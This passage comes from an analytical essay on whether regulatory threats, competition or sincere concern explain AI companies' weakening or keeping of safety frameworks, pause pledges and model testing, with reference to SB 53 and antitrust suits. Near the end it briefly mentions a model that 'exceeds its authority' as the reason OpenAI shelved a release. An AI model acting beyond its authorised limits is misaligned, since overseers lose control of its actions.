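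The California law also affects how companies weaken their commitments. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This makes quiet edits riskier, so an open explanation is weaker evidence of a company's character. Eight weeks after this duty took effect, Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its pause pledge. It had explained earlier revisions when no such law existed, though it left some changes out of its public summaries.

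What companies do beyond the law is still informative, and Anthropic and OpenAI have made it easier to see. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI has a similar pair of documents. The law may not require promises that appear only in the voluntary document. The separation may also protect the companies, since the duty to comply could apply only to the legal document. SB 53 limits this protection by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

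No state law required Anthropic's weapons classifiers, OpenAI's monitoring of its training runs, the sharing of models with the government, or the pauses of 2026. Most of the remaining useful evidence therefore comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it is of little use for judging the rest of the industry.

### Competition and the law against slowing down together

The date of the revocation is also a poor way to separate the effect of the weaker regulatory threat from the effect of competition. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model close to the best that OpenAI then sold, and let anyone download it. A company that loosened its rules that spring could have been reacting to either event.

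The content of the changes is better evidence of the companies' motives than the timing. OpenAI added a clause about rivals' safeguards, and Anthropic made its remaining promises to pause depend on its competitors. Companies worried only about regulators would not need these provisions, and companies that had stopped worrying about regulators could have deleted their promises without saying what they would do if a rival behaved recklessly.

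Competing companies also take a legal risk if they slow down together. On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that the industry coordinate its pace. A lawsuit reported nine days later alleged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI had illegally agreed to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). In November, online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development (LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026)).

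A company can therefore face one lawsuit for slowing down with its rivals and another for not slowing down. The claims in both were unproven when filed. Still, the antitrust risk gives each company a reason to decide alone, which is when restraint hurts it most. It also gives a company that wants to slow down a reason to ask for a law, since companies bound by the same rule don't need an agreement among themselves.

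### Government customers, incidents and money already spent

The government is both a customer and a regulator, and the two roles can pull companies in different directions. Google probably dropped its weapons ban because it wanted defence work, but Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands and lost federal business. Neither case concerns the safeguards against catastrophic risk that make up most of the table. The Pentagon gains nothing as a customer from a weaker pause pledge, and in June 2026 federal officials thought Anthropic's protections against hacking were too weak. Companies may have kept sharing models with federal testers because they wanted the government, as a customer, to trust their products.

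Incidents are the best explanation for the pauses of 2026, but they can't explain the earlier retreats. Nobody has reported a breach in spring 2025 that would have led a company to loosen its rules. At most, the absence of a serious accident may have made the old rules look excessive. Incidents therefore don't help settle whether competition or the lifted regulatory threat better explains the retreats.

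Earlier spending may explain much of why the safeguards persisted. By January 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic had testing teams, report templates and contacts at the government's institute, which newcomers would have had to pay to create. The stable ranking in the scorecards fits this explanation, but differences in company motives would explain it equally well, because a company that cares about safety would also have started early.

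Recurring costs are a better test. Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's monitoring cost money to run regardless of past spending, so a company that keeps paying for them must have a current reason.

### Acting on the election early

Companies could also have relaxed their safeguards before the revocation, since Trump had campaigned on it. If they did, the table starts too late, and the right comparison is with early 2024.

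The evidence is mixed. Anthropic's October 2024 revision, which loosened some rules and added others, came about two weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, when both the state and federal threats had become less certain. But OpenAI and Anthropic had signed federal testing agreements only that August, when a company expecting the threat to disappear would have had good reason to wait a few months.

Companies can also react late, since a rewrite can take a year, as Anthropic's did. If a reaction can come months before the revocation or up to a year after it, almost any retreat between mid-2024 and early 2026 could count as a response. It is then very hard to refute the threat explanation with dates, so they offer little support for it.

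### The argument for crediting the companies

Anthropic makes this argument on its own behalf in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It claims that the policy pushed it to build better weapons classifiers and encouraged rivals to adopt similar frameworks, and that the principles behind those frameworks helped inform the rules in California, New York and Europe. California's legislators agree in part, having found in SB 53 that the major developers had already voluntarily made published frameworks "an industry best practice".

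If that is right, governments copied the companies, the reverse of what the threat explanation supposes. The rest of the record can be read as support for this view, since fear of federal regulation explains none of it well. Anthropic published its policy before Biden signed his order. It switched on ASL-3 when nobody in Washington was asking it to, and defied the Pentagon when this was expensive. OpenAI shelved its planned flagship in the same month that Trump rejected guardrails. Executives asked for binding laws that the president did not want.

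The argument about who copied whom has two weaknesses. First, Anthropic wrote its policy two months after making promises to the White House, so the policy came before the executive order but after the threat of regulation had begun. Second, in the same finding, California legislators said that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently, which is why they made reporting mandatory.

This reading is worst at explaining Anthropic's pause pledge. A company acting from its own concern about a danger should become more careful as the danger gets closer, but Anthropic dropped the pledge when it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached the relevant threshold. Defenders reply that pausing alone would not have reduced the danger. That may be correct, but it means that Anthropic's rivals determined how much restraint it could offer, however sincere it was.

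### The argument for crediting the threat

Turner Lee predicted in the winter of 2024–25 that companies would give safety less priority once federal pressure eased. Tegmark has concluded more broadly that only legally binding standards will work. Neither argument depends on executives having been insincere, because companies can believe in a safeguard and still do less to maintain it when nobody is likely to require it of them or their rivals.

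The cluster of early retreats is not the only evidence for this view. Companies published almost no new frameworks after the Seoul deadline passed. Microsoft made one of the clearest pause pledges in the industry, and the moratorium on state laws was also among its top priorities. A company trying to forestall regulation would do both, because a good voluntary promise helps it argue that a law is unnecessary.

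The best evidence that the regulatory threat mattered is how closely the surviving safeguards match the law. Companies have kept or improved their frameworks and model reports, which California and the EU now regulate. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and arguably Meta have weakened their promises to stop, which no US state requires. The EU's code does ask signatories to go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable, but it lets each company write the criteria. Competition could also explain this pattern, since frameworks and reports cost companies less than pauses. Some of the improvements also came before the laws applied.

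The ASL-3 activation is the hardest case to explain on this reading, because federal rules were very unlikely by then. The European duties were due to start in August, and California's bill had not yet become law. A company preparing for either could have done much less and waited much longer.

### The argument that competition set the level throughout

Kaplan expressed this view from inside a company when he spoke of competitors "blazing ahead," and Wachter and Bankston reached a similar view from outside. Karnofsky goes further and doubts that any leading AI company would slow down significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's.

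On this account, the threat of federal regulation mattered little even under Biden. In 2023, safety frameworks were easy to publish and helped companies recruit staff and look responsible, so rivals strengthened their commitments to match one another. As models approached the thresholds, those promises became harder to keep, and companies followed one another in weakening them. OpenAI, Google and Meta wrote frameworks that let them relax their requirements when rivals were careless, and Anthropic's original policy had already left room for this while the federal threat was growing. The prospect of a law matters here only because a law would bind every company at once.

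Competitive pressure best fits the retreats but has the most trouble explaining the restraint of autumn 2026. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra without any known agreement that its rivals would do the same. The antitrust claim, if true, would explain that restraint, because companies that had agreed to slow down together would not lose ground to one another. But only two of the four defendants, OpenAI and Anthropic, are known to have paused training.

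OpenAI may have shelved the release simply to protect its sales, since a model that exceeds its authority is a bad product. That motive is a much less convincing explanation for the 11 days in September when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, because customers do not buy training runs and rivals could use the time to catch up.
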